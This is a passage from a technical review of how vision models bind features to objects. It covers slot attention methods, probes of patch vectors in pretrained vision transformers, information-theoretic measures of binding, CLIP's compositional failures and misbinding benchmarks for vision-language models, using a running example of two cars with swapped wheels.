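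If each wheel has its own slot, the network can represent the wheel's material and position separately from the car's. But the slots form an unordered set, with no pointer from a wheel to its car. Without positions, the original scene and the scene with exchanged wheels would both consist of a red body, a blue body, four steel wheels and four gold ones. This is the superposition catastrophe among slots instead of features. Positions distinguish the scenes, but a later network has to infer from them which wheels belong to which car, which is easy if the cars are far apart and harder if they are parked bumper to bumper.

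Adding slots also has practical limits. According to *CGSA* (2026), methods for photographs usually keep to ten slots or fewer so that training converges and the slots do not collapse. Two car bodies, eight wheels and a background would need eleven. The patch grid also limits how small a part can be and still get its own mask. DINOSAUR's masks for photographs had 14 × 14 cells. On a car seven cells wide, each wheel might cover only one cell, so its bolts could not have separate masks.

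*CGSA*, which adapts object detectors to new kinds of images, gets around the limit on slots by first dividing the image among *n* coarse slots and then refining these into *n*² fine slots. If it recorded which coarse slot each fine slot came from, it could link wheels to cars. However, it uses the fine slots to get more visual detail for detecting objects, not to label parts and wholes.

### Merging slots that overlap

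Another response to the choice of slot number is to start with plenty of slots and combine the surplus. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, look for pairs of slots that attend to the same patches. If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are two slots' shares of patch *i*, their overlap is

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ).

The method merges the two slots that overlap most into a weighted average, giving more weight to the slot with more attention, and adds together their shares of each patch. It repeats this until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold, which comes from the distribution of overlaps in the training data. Merging begins only after the slots have settled.

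Adding this step to DINOSAUR raised its class overlap on COCO from 38.8 to 42.78. On Pascal VOC, where images contain fewer objects, class overlap rose from 51.2 to 55.34 and instance overlap from 44.0 to 47.83. Switching off surplus slots without merging them left the class score at 51.15, so the gain did not come just from having fewer slots. Merging slots only after training raised the class score less, to 52.68.

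Under this formula, two slots that each take half of every patch on a car have an overlap of 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. This is the highest possible value, because the shares of a patch cannot add up to more than 1. If one slot takes the bodywork and the other takes a wheel, and they share no patches, the overlap is zero. Merging therefore removes duplicate slots for the same region, but it does not combine a cleanly separated wheel with the rest of its car.

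If a wheel's slot overlaps its car's slot enough for the two to merge, their vectors are averaged and the wheel no longer has its own. If the slot for the bodywork had three times as much attention as the slot for the wheel, the merged vector would be three quarters bodywork and one quarter wheel. Keeping the original slots and recording the merger would produce a small tree of parts and wholes, but Chatzisavvas and colleagues discard the second slot because they want one vector for each object.

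### Several levels of slots

Hierarchical Slot Attention (*HSA*; Madan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the image in three ways at once by running three Slot Attention modules on the same patch features. On COCO, one module has two slots for foreground and background, another has six for categories such as cars and people, and the third has 11 for individual objects. Each module has its own decoder. For 10% of the training images, the model is also trained on correct masks at all three levels. An additional training term matches each fine slot to the coarse slot it most resembles and pushes the two to be more similar.

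The next table gives ARI, a score similar to FG-ARI. Madan and colleagues compared their model with five existing slot models, which they trained separately for each level, with and without the labelled masks. The table shows the best of the five in each case.

| Level | Best separate model, no labels | Best separate model, 10% labels | Hierarchical Slot Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground and background | 29.9 | 52.2 | 69.0 |
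| Categories | 40.6 | 43.1 | 55.2 |
| Individual objects | 36.7 | 37.1 | 47.1 |

The hierarchy contributed little to these gains. Adding labelled masks raised the score by 14 to 21 points at each level. Then adding the term that links the levels changed the score by at most 0.3 points, and slightly lowered it for individual objects. The slots also nested only about as well as those of separate SPOT models trained without a link between levels. On average, 86.4% of an object slot's attention fell within a single category slot, compared with 86.3% for the separate models.

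The levels also have no place for parts such as wheels. Both cars should share a slot for cars at the middle level and have separate slots at the finest level, so the levels relate a kind to its instances rather than a whole to its parts. One could add a fourth module for parts and train it on labelled wheels, but resemblance would be a poor guide for linking the wheels to cars. Although a particular car resembles cars in general, a wheel resembles other wheels more than it resembles a car. If the two cars are alike, there is also no way to tell from resemblance which one a wheel belongs to.

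Better separation of parts could also go unnoticed, or even lower a model's score. Madan and colleagues found that their model sometimes separated ski poles from a skier or a plate from the food on it. These sensible divisions counted as errors under ARI because the reference masks did not include them. Mean best overlap also penalizes such divisions. If wheels cover a fifth of a car and have their own slots, the best match for the car is the bodywork's slot, which scores at most 80 out of 100.

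### Are slots still needed?

Researchers had mainly compared slot models on how well they find objects. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argued that general segmentation models had largely solved that problem. Segmentation models learn from images with object masks and then outline objects in other kinds of images. Rubinstein and colleagues tested two of them, HQES and SAM, on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, which show realistic scanned objects on detailed backgrounds, with 11 to 23 objects per scene in MOVi-E. The slot model FT-Dinosaur, an improved DINOSAUR, had been trained on these datasets, but the two segmentation models had not. Each model's score is its mean best overlap for individual objects.

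| Model | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|
| FT-Dinosaur | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 73.5 | 69.7 |

Slot models have improved since then but still score below HQES. In experiments by Chatzisavvas and colleagues, SPOT with merged slots reached 41.39 on MOVi-E, which closes about a third of the gap. The coarse masks of slot models may account for some of the remaining difference. On FG-ARI, which is less sensitive to exact outlines, FT-Dinosaur was closer to HQES, at 71.1 against 87.2.

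Rubinstein and colleagues also showed how to get a separate vector for each object without slots. Their method, OCCAM, cuts out each object along its mask, places it on a grey background and passes it through an ordinary image encoder. For the two cars, the encoder would process one car at a time, so it could not mix up the blue car's gold wheels with the red car's features.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the method on images whose backgrounds mislead classifiers, such as waterbirds photographed on land. For the hardest group of images in that dataset, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0% when they used the correct answer to choose which cut-out to classify. Without it, accuracy was 86.8%. On another dataset, ImageNet-9, choosing a cut-out without the correct answer gave 88.6% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for the unaltered image. They accept that choosing the relevant object is still an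 open problem.

OCCAM does not solve the problem of parts either. It assigns each pixel to a single mask, so a wheel is either included in the car's mask or separate from it, as with slots. A segmentation model that produced overlapping masks could do better, because a wheel's mask would lie inside its car's mask, showing that the wheel belongs to that car.

One argument for slots is that they can learn to group without hand-drawn masks. Rubinstein and colleagues question how much this should count. They note that infants learn about objects from motion and depth as well as from still images, and they see no reason for researchers to avoid useful data. Their argument is persuasive where masks are plentiful, but weaker for parts such as wheels and bolts, because someone would first have to decide which parts to label and at what level.

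Segmentation models may also contain something like slots. OCCAM uses segmentation models only to produce masks and leaves the description of each object to another network. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) studies the object representations that form inside a segmentation model as it computes the masks. If those representations keep objects separate, slots and segmentation differ mainly in how they train a network to have one vector per object.

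A stronger argument for slots is that they give later parts of a system a compact description of the scene. In *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a red cube and move it to a target. They kept the control network the same and varied only its visual input, which came from two cameras. With seven SPOT slots per camera, the robot succeeded in 55.0% of trials with new positions of the cube and target. It succeeded in 32.6% with one DINO vector per camera and in 31.7% with 16 patch vectors per camera.

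The slots did better than an input with more than twice as many vectors. However, the 16 patches were only a sample of the 196 available, while the slots drew on all of them. A test with all 196 patches gave 1.0%, but memory limits forced the researchers to remove earlier frames from the input and plan only one step ahead, so they do not attribute this poor result to the number of patches. They also did not test vectors from a segmentation model, a comparison that would have directly addressed Rubinstein and colleagues' challenge.

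When the robot had to stack one cube on another, it succeeded in 5.3% of trials, and in 72% it never grasped the cube. Li and colleagues attribute this to the arm hiding the cube from one of the cameras. Their slots were reset at every frame, so they kept no information about an object that had gone out of sight.

Models for video carry slots over from frame to frame, but a slot may switch to a different object. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this problem to the averaging in step 4. Suppose the red car passes behind the blue one, and its slot gets only 0.05 of each of ten patches, while the blue car's slot gets 0.95. Dividing each share by its slot's total gives both slots a weight of 0.1 on every patch. The red car's slot therefore takes in the blue car's features as strongly as the blue car's own slot does, despite its much smaller share of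 each patch.

Tran and colleagues multiply each weight by the square root of the slot's original share, which reduces the red car's weights to about 0.02 and leaves the blue car's at almost 0.1. They also give each slot a second vector that changes more slowly and represents which object the slot is following. Together, these changes raised FG-ARI above earlier methods by 3.7 points on synthetic videos and 9.7 points on YouTube videos.

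## Image patches in pretrained vision transformers: telling identical cars apart

An ordinary vision transformer has one vector for each patch instead of slots, and a car usually covers many patches. If the network keeps track of which patches make up the red car, the evidence must be in how their vectors relate to one another. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from two patch vectors whether the patches belong to the same object. They left the transformers unchanged and used ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects.

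### Why the probe multiplies

Let **x** and **y** be the vectors of two patches at the same layer, and let σ be a function that turns any number into a probability. Three of the probes were:

- linear: σ(**w** · **x** + **w** · **y** + *b*)
- quadratic: σ((**W**₁**x**) · (**W**₂**y**) + *b*), where the matrices reduce each vector to a shorter one before multiplying
- class-based: **p** · **q**, where **p** and **q** list the probabilities that each patch shows a car, a boat and so on, computed as **p** = softmax(**Cx** + **b**) and **q** = softmax(**Cy** + **b**)

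To see why adding is not enough, suppose one entry of the patch vector is +1 on the left car and −1 on the right car.

| Location of the two patches | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the left car | 2 | 1 |
| Both on the right car | −2 | 1 |
| One on each car | 0 | −1 |

A single cut-off on the product separates the mixed pairs from the others, but no single cut-off on the sum does. Attention also compares tokens by multiplying, so a network that stores the relation as a product could use it to direct attention.

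The class-based probe has a different weakness, which is that it gives a high score to any two patches that show cars, even if the cars are different. Li and colleagues also tried assigning each patch to a numbered object and comparing the numbers. From the middle layers onwards, the quadratic probe did better than all these alternatives. It also did better than a version that multiplied only matching entries of the two vectors, which suggests that the signal is spread over many entries.

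Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always predicting "different" gives 72.6% accuracy. The quadratic probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, 84.2% on a transformer trained with class labels, 82.9% on CLIP, and only 76.3% on MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches.

### Identical red cars

To find where binding breaks down, Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat, then tracked the probe's scores through the layers of DINOv2. In early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as the red of a car or the boat's hull. In middle layers, it grouped patches from the same object. In late layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together.

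A simpler image with two identical cars and a boat shows the trade-off. In DINOv2-Large, which has 24 layers, pairs of patches from different cars correctly scored close to 0 before layer 12, but pairs from the same car scored only about 0.5 in the earliest layers. The same-car scores then rose towards 1, but so did the different-car scores, and by the last layer many of those were also close to 1.

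Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss of position information. They prove that if two patches look the same and have the same position code, attention gives them identical outputs, because their queries, keys and values are identical. Position must therefore distinguish identical cars, as it does in Slot Attention. Patch coordinates were markedly harder to decode from layer 21 with a linear probe, and Li and colleagues suggest that the network discards position once it no longer needs it.

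*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) partly supports this. In a DINO model, positional information shrank from many dimensions in the early layers to about two in the final ones. But two dimensions are enough to encode a row and a column, so the network may have compressed the cars' locations rather than lost them.

A further experiment used four identical cars, A to D, aligned with the patch grid so that every patch on one car had an exact counterpart on the others. Li and colleagues assume that a patch vector is the sum of a feature part and a binding part, **h** = **f** + **b**. Counterparts look the same, so subtracting them should nearly cancel the features:

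**h**_B − **h**_A ≈ **b**_B − **b**_A

The differences for cars B, C and D formed three separate clusters along the three main directions of variation. So all the patches on car B differed from their counterparts on car A in roughly the same way, as if the network had added a label for car B to each one, like the identifier vectors in some language models.

However, every patch on car B is also offset from its counterpart on car A by the same distance and direction, so a code for position alone could produce the same three clusters. The experiment shows that patches on one car share something, but not whether it marks the car or the car's place in the image.

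### Shuffling and injecting the signal

Li and colleagues next tested whether the network uses the signal. In two middle layers, the probe's scores correlated weakly with the next layer's attention weights (0.16 and 0.20). At layer 18, they also used the probe's matrix to isolate the binding component of each patch vector. In one intervention, they shuffled these components among the patches of an image. In the other, they used the correct outlines to replace the component of every patch on an object with that object's average. They then retrained a linear readout to outline the image's contents and measured how much its outlines overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

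| Measure | Unchanged | Shuffled | Object average injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap for classes | 44.14 | 39.20 | 43.59 |
| Overlap for individual objects | 35.14 | 28.19 | 37.02 |
| DINO training loss | 0.6182 | 0.6749 | not measured |

Shuffling did the most damage to the outlines of individual objects, as expected if it disrupts binding. It also raised the training loss, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that binding serves the pretraining objective. But shuffling would also do harm if the isolated part contained other useful information, such as the object's class. The injection result is even weaker evidence, because the correct outlines supplied part of the answer. Li and colleagues accept that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance, and that the clean split between features and binding is a simplification.

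### Distance and class

An overall accuracy of 90% leaves open whether a car's front wheel is linked to its rear one or only to the bodywork beside it. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answers for two patches of the same object depend on the distance *d* between them, counted in patches. The probability of the answer "same" closely followed

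P(same) = *a* e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

where λ sets how quickly the signal fades and *c* is the level at which it stops fading. For DINOv3 on the COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches. The fitted values were λ ≈ 5.5 and *c* ≈ 0.43, and the formula explained 97% of the variation. With this λ, the fading part halves about every four patches.

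The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. It did worse on large objects mainly because their patches can be farther apart. At any given distance, it recognised nearly the same share of pairs on large and small objects.

Singal notes that some decay is unsurprising, since neighbouring patches tend to have similar features. Three kinds of probe all showed the decay, although the drop from near to far pairs in DINOv3 ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. The probes were trained on pairs in which closeness was itself a clue, because patches of the same object are usually closer together than patches of different objects. Some of the decay may therefore come from what the probes learned about distance rather than from a limit in the transformer.

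Singal concludes that the constant *c*, the part of the signal that does not fade, reflects class. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects when they belonged to the same class. This gap was 12.6 points after matching for distance and 13.1 after matching for size, but only 4.8 to 6.0 points when a simple cut-off on the similarity of the two vectors replaced the probe. If Singal is right, two distant patches on the red car are linked partly because both belong to a car, which also links them to the blue car. Across layers, *c* and the gap tend to rise and fall together, which supports this reading, but Singal measured only four layers in each model.

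### Attention heads that separate instances

A probe trained on ordinary pairs of image patches rarely has to tell two cars apart. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reconstructs the sampling that Li and colleagues used and finds that only 1.0% of pairs came from two instances of the same class. Its own, stricter test compares pairs from one object with pairs from two objects of the same class. It also matches the two groups on the distance and direction between patches, so the probe cannot use class or closeness to tell whether two patches belong to the same object.

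The score in this test is the probability that a pair of patches from the same object ranks above a pair from different objects, so 0.5 is chance. Across eight pretrained transformers, the similarity of patch vectors scored 0.55 to 0.63. Attention heads are the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights, and comparisons inside the best heads scored 0.62 to 0.81.

These heads seem to work by sending all the patches of an object to the same place for information. If *A*ᵢⱼ is the attention that patch *i* pays to patch *j*, and **p**ⱼ is the position of patch *j*, the "attention address" of patch *i* is

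**μ**ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ**p**ⱼ

which is the average position it reads from. When the researchers pasted two identical zebras into a scene, each zebra's patches had their own address. Moving one zebra shifted its address by 4.7 patches on average and the other's by only 1.0.

This happened in layer 10 of a 12-layer DINOv2 model. Attention computes its queries and keys from the patch vectors, so the vectors entering that layer must still contain enough information to separate the zebras. The merging that Li and colleagues observed is therefore partly due to their probe, whose training did little to teach it this distinction. The two results may also describe slightly different depths, since layer 10 of 12 is proportionally a little earlier than layer 21 of 24.

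An intervention shows that the head's query controls where the head reads. The researchers copied the part of the query that favours certain locations from a patch on one person into the query of a patch on another. Before the edit, the head favoured the edited patch's own person by 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1. Afterwards, it favoured the other person by 0.22. Later heads still favoured the original person, so the edit did not reassign the patch throughout the network.

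### The effect of pretraining

Li and colleagues concluded from MAE's low score that binding depends on the pretraining objective. Other tests rank the models differently.

In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) placed two dots on photographs of overlapping objects and asked people whether both dots were on the same object, matching the distances between dots. People were right 90% of the time. The researchers then tested whether a small network could answer the same question from the last layer of each vision model. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) used the quadratic probe on images of two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart. The table compares both tests with those in *Objects as Addresses* and those of Li and colleagues, who used larger models.

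| Training | Li and colleagues: photographs | Adeli and colleagues: overlapping objects | Tartaglini and Lepori: identical blobs | *Objects as Addresses*: same class, best attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 89.0% | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| Class labels | 84.2% | 70.6–72.2% | 95.5% | 0.65 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | not tested | 90.4–91.3% | 0.78 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 80.7% | 99.0% | 0.81 |

MAE comes last on ordinary photographs but first on identical blobs and on objects of the same class. This is probably because a model can do well on ordinary pairs by recognising cars, boats and roads, without separating one car from another. *Objects as Addresses* reports that, on pairs sampled as Li and colleagues did, knowing whether two patches have the same class is enough to score 0.948. Singal also found almost no signal in MAE, but used a single layer and probe and did not restrict the comparison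 to objects of the same class.

Pretraining matters, though not in the simple way that MAE's first result suggested. DINOv2 does well in all four columns, and training with class labels gives the weakest results on overlapping objects and on objects of the same class. Adeli and colleagues also took models trained with class labels and fine-tuned them to reproduce the pattern of similarities between DINOv3's patches. Accuracy on the dot task rose by about 8 to 18 points.

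### A wheel and its car

All these tests check whether two patches belong to the same whole object. Singal also tested parts, using ADE20K's labels for which parts belong to which objects. Each test paired a patch on a part, such as a handle, with one on the whole, such as a mug. The probe grouped the part with its whole as often as it grouped two patches of the whole, and far more often than it grouped patches of unrelated objects.

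We can infer that a patch on a gold wheel would be linked to the blue bodywork as strongly as two patches of bodywork are linked to each other. These links, combined with the features in each patch, are enough to tell which car has the gold wheels, because the patches that look like gold wheels go with the blue body in the original scene and with the red one after the swap. But the model still has to combine the links with the features. Huang and colleagues treat which patches belong together and which features belong together as separate questions, and the answer may change when a model pools its patches into one vector.

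The same-object signal doesn't mark the wheel as a part. The probe gives the same score whichever patch comes first, so it can't indicate that the wheel is part of the car rather than the reverse. Its training labels also treated everything within an object's outline as one thing, so training did not reward it for detecting a boundary around the wheel. The result shows that the probe does not exclude parts from their wholes, but it does not rule out a separate signal for parts elsewhere in the network.

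Patch features indicate what kind of part a patch shows. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (2026) sorts image regions into kinds of part by comparing their average DINO features with a set of prototypes, without further training. The features blur where a patch straddles the boundary between two parts. A network could use these features to find the patches that look like wheels, and the same-object signal to assign them to cars. To notice that a car has three wheels instead of four, it would also have to separate the wheels from one another, but the same-object signal groups them all together. The gaps between the wheels could help, as could a second signal for patches of the same part.

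*Objects as Addresses* provides stronger evidence that different parts of one instance are bound together. It paired a head, torso, arm or leg with a different part of either the same person or someone else, again matching distance and direction. The similarity of patch vectors told same-person pairs from different-person pairs with a score of 0.651, while the attention addresses scored 0.935. A person's head and leg look different, but their patches read from the same region. The same might be true of a car's wheels and bodywork, although the test covered only people.

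### Two cars bumper to bumper

Two adjacent cars pose the problems of distance and class together. Suppose the red car's rear wheel is three patches from the blue car's front wheel and nine from its own front wheel. With λ = 5.5, the fading part of the link between the red car's wheels has dropped to 19% of its initial strength. Most of what remains of the link is the constant part, which, in Singal's interpretation, does little to distinguish one car from another.

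The network could still connect the red car's wheels through a chain of short links between neighboring patches along the bodywork. But one false link where the bumpers touch would join the two cars. The change from red to blue paint makes such a link less likely. If the cars are identical, the network has to rely on position and outline.

Outlines help. In the images that Tartaglini and Lepori used, the gap between the blobs was narrower than a patch, yet the probe was more than 90% correct on every model. Shuffling each blob's patches, or rotating them, broke up the outline and lowered the best accuracy by 6 to 12 points. Some attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, responded to contours that continued from one patch to the next, and disabling these heads often reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. A continuous outline could connect a car's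 bonnet to its roof, but a wheel has a closed outline of its own, so continuity might help find the wheel without showing which car it is on.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *TRACE* that programs which outline objects by clustering DINO features often merge neighbours of the same class. When they used DINOv2's attention maps to add boundaries between objects, the precision of one such program fell from 3.1 to 2.6 out of 100, whereas attention maps from an image generator raised it from 3.1 to 8.2. However, their method averages the maps over all heads, which could obscure the few heads that separate instances.

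Clustering patches by the location-seeking part of one selected head's queries worked better. *Objects as Addresses* reports an FG-ARI of 61.5 for this method on 1,587 COCO photographs with repeated objects, compared with 28.9 for clustering DINOv2's final patch vectors and 35.6 for the slot model SPOT. The score covers only patches on objects, and the complete outlines were less accurate. In some examples the method separated animals that touched or overlapped, but the researchers do not claim that it always does.

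## One summary vector for a crowded image: how much binding survives

The patch vectors may record that the blue car has gold wheels and the red car has steel ones, but many vision models finish by condensing all the patches into a single vector. Huang and colleagues devised a way to measure, in bits, how much of this pairing survives that step.

### Measuring binding in bits

Their measure uses the feature code *F* (which features are present) and the object code *O* (which combinations of them are present). Let *Z* be the network's vector for the scene. The entropy *H*(*O*) is the average number of bits needed to specify the object code, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the number still needed once *Z* is known. Binding information is the difference:

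*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

Suppose a scene contains two cars, each red or blue with steel or gold wheels, and the two are never identical. This allows six scenes, which we take to be equally likely.

| Cars in the scene | Features present |
|---|---|
| Red with steel, red with gold | red, steel, gold |
| Blue with steel, blue with gold | blue, steel, gold |
| Red with steel, blue with steel | red, blue, steel |
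| Red with gold, blue with gold | red, blue, gold |
| Red with steel, blue with gold | red, blue, steel, gold |
| Red with gold, blue with steel | red, blue, steel, gold |

Specifying one of six scenes takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. A vector that records only the features identifies the first four scenes exactly but cannot tell the last two apart. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty in a third of all scenes, or 0.33 bits on average, so the vector's binding information is 2.25 bits. That is 87% of the total, even though the vector fails whenever the wheels could be swapped.

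Huang and colleagues therefore also define a version that subtracts what the features explain:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = *I*(*O*; *Z*) − *I*(*F*; *Z*)

The subtraction works because the object code determines the feature code. For the vector that records only features, both terms are 2.25 bits, so the result is zero. A vector that distinguishes all six scenes gets the maximum, 2.58 − 2.25 = 0.33 bits.

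For a real network, probes have to estimate *H*(*O* | *Z*). A probe that assigns probability *p* to the correct answer has a loss of −log₂ *p* bits, and its average loss cannot fall below *H*(*O* | *Z*). If a probe assigned 90% probability to the correct scene of the two swapped ones, its loss would be 0.15 bits instead of 1, and it would recover 85% of the binding information beyond the features.

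### Eighteen objects in one vector

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues probed the final layer of DINOv2-Large using images of 18 coloured shapes, no two alike. Each image used six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, and the test images used sets of colours and shapes that were absent from the training images. The object code took 39.9 bits and the feature code took 7.0, leaving 32.9 bits for the pairing of colours with shapes.

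| Probe | Input | Binding information recovered | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | summary token | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | summary token | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep network | summary token | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Attention | all patch vectors | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The attention probe learns a query for each possible object, averages the patches weighted by how well each matches the query, and applies a quadratic readout to the average. When the object was in the image, the highest weight almost always fell on that object's patch. So the final layer still holds nearly all the pairings, but more than half of them are either missing from the summary token or present in a form the probes couldn't recover. The deep network recovered only about 1.5 bits more than the much smaller quadratic probe, which suggests that the summary token holds little more to recover.

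The linear probe's 0.8% depends partly on how it was calculated. Huang and colleagues subtracted the 5.4 bits of feature information that a quadratic probe had recovered. Subtracting the 2.6 bits that a linear probe recovered would instead give about 9%. Either way, the linear probe misses most of the pairing that the quadratic one recovers.

To learn how the token stores the pairing, Huang and colleagues tested a restricted quadratic probe with one matrix for each colour and one for each shape:

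score for a red square = (*U*_red *Z*) · (*V*_square *Z*)

The probe had to use the same *U*_red for every red object and the same *V*_square for every square. It had a sixth as many parameters as the ordinary quadratic probe, but its loss was only 2.4 bits higher. Much of the pairing in the token is therefore a match between a colour reading and a shape reading, similar to the match between two patches in the same-object probe.

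This matters for interpretability methods that treat features as directions. An entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary activates when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so it can detect only what a linear probe could. A researcher might find directions for red, blue, steel and gold but none for "red with steel", and wrongly conclude that the model stored only a list of features. A second network that read many entries together might still recover the pairing. Editing would be unpredictable too, because if a score is a product of two readings of *Z*, adding a fixed "gold" direction changes the score for gold wheels by an amount that depends on what else is in the image.

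Further experiments joined the summary token to the average of the patch vectors. In scenes of three-dimensional shapes, lowering the camera so that objects hid one another reduced the binding information beyond features from 58.7% to 45.0%. With seven colours and seven shapes, increasing the image size from 224 to 336 pixels raised CLIP's share from 47.7% to 56.4%. Photographs labelled with object classes and colours gave 41.8% to 46.4%, but Huang and colleagues had to assume that objects in them occur independently of one another.

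They acknowledge that the method needs a fixed list of discrete features, and that a probe may find information the network never uses. Their objects also had no annotated parts. Covering the two cars would require either listing every combination of bodywork and wheels as a separate object, or applying the measure separately to wheels and to cars.

### CLIP has the pairings but does not compare them

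CLIP, for example, holds such information without using it. One encoder turns an image into a single vector, another does the same for a caption, and the similarity of the two vectors measures how well they match. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports a test, following work by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, in which CLIP had to choose between two captions for each image of two objects. One caption was correct and the other had the attributes swapped, such as "blue cube and red sphere" for a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP chose correctly 50% to 58% of the time on three synthetic datasets, where guessing gives 50%. A model that treats images and captions as bags of words, or unordered collections of concepts, would do about as well.

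*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* shows a map of the image regions that raised CLIP's score for the caption "a green square". The picture contained no green square, and the map highlighted a red square and a green circle.

But both encoders had kept the pairings. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes to name the colour or other attribute of a given object, and tested them on combinations left out of training. The probes were right 95% to 99% of the time on image vectors and at least 99% of the time on caption vectors. These results are far above 50%, which is a fairer baseline than the 12% or 25% expected from guessing at random among all attributes, because knowing which two colours are in a scene is enough to guess right half the time.

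The fault therefore lay in the comparison. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the caption vector by a learned matrix *A*:

score = image vector · (*A* × caption vector)

Accuracy rose to between 94% and 97%. No matrix could have achieved this if the text encoder had only added up its features. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training did not reward aligning the pairings, because matching the concepts is usually enough to find the right caption. The matrix helped less on photographs, raising accuracy from 63% to 69% in one test of attributes and from 62% to 74% in one with swapped captions. Retraining the encoders gave 71% and 75% on the same tests.

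These results seem to conflict with the 0.8% that a linear probe recovered from DINOv2, since for any given caption the score above is also a weighted sum of the image vector's entries. The difference is probably due mainly to crowding. In Koishigarina and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of linear probes on image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Huang and colleagues used a different model and 18 objects with recurring colours and shapes. A linear probe did detect a red sphere among up to 35 green spheres and red cubes with more than 80% accuracy, but with only two other kinds of object present, it only had to detect that one object differed from the rest. The matrix might therefore identify which of two cars has the gold wheels but fail when the image contains many cars.

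### Errors in models that answer questions

A vision-language model, such as a chatbot that accepts images, usually passes all the patch vectors to a language model, so it does not depend on a single summary vector, but it still makes binding errors. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four always found a green circle among red circles, however many there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number rose towards 50. Accuracy in such searches can also overstate a model's ability, because, as *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) points out, simpler models often answer "no" by default, which is correct whenever the target is absent.

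Campbell and colleagues traced the errors to shared features by counting "feature triplets". In a triplet, one pair of objects shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A red car with steel wheels, a red car with gold wheels and a blue car with gold wheels form a triplet, and mixing up their features can produce a blue car with steel wheels that isn't in the scene. When the models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects, they made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets. Separating the objects reduced errors in a visual puzzle made of three pairs of shapes. GPT-4v named all the features correctly in 85% of trials when the pairs shared one image and in 100% when each pair had its own.

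More recent models do better but still make these errors. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, collected 524 images with groups of three to six objects of the same class and asked questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?" They counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it matched another object in the group. For some questions, they also cropped the image to the object they were asking about.

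| Model | Correct, all questions | Misbinding, all questions | Misbinding, subset, full image | Misbinding, subset, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Cropping out the other objects more than halved LLaVA's error rate but slightly raised the rates of the two strongest models. If all the errors had been binding errors, cropping should have removed nearly all of them. Some crops still showed part of a neighbouring object, but other errors were probably plain colour mistakes, such as calling a blue car black when a black car stood elsewhere in the image. The strongest models may therefore have made few true binding errors.

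Xu and colleagues also found that about 80% of the misbound answers came from an object next to the correct one. Picking another object in the group at random would give an adjacent one about 60% of the time, because most groups had only three objects. The excess still suggests that neighbours interfere most, which would be a problem for images of cars parked in a row. Asking models to list every object and its colour before answering lowered misbinding for InternVL3-8B from 14.0% to 9.7%, but cut LLaVA's overall accuracy from 54.4% to 31.8%.

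The benchmark covers only colours and omits the strongest models of late 2026. Xu and colleagues caution that the rates for parts may differ. Image generators have a similar weakness. In *SANEval* (2026), Imagen 4.0's score for giving objects the right colours fell from 0.60 for prompts with one object to 0.34 for prompts with more than ten, and GPT Image 1's fell from 0.62 to 0.45. Much of the shortfall from a perfect score is unrelated to binding, since both models scored well below 1 even with a single object.

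### Position as a label

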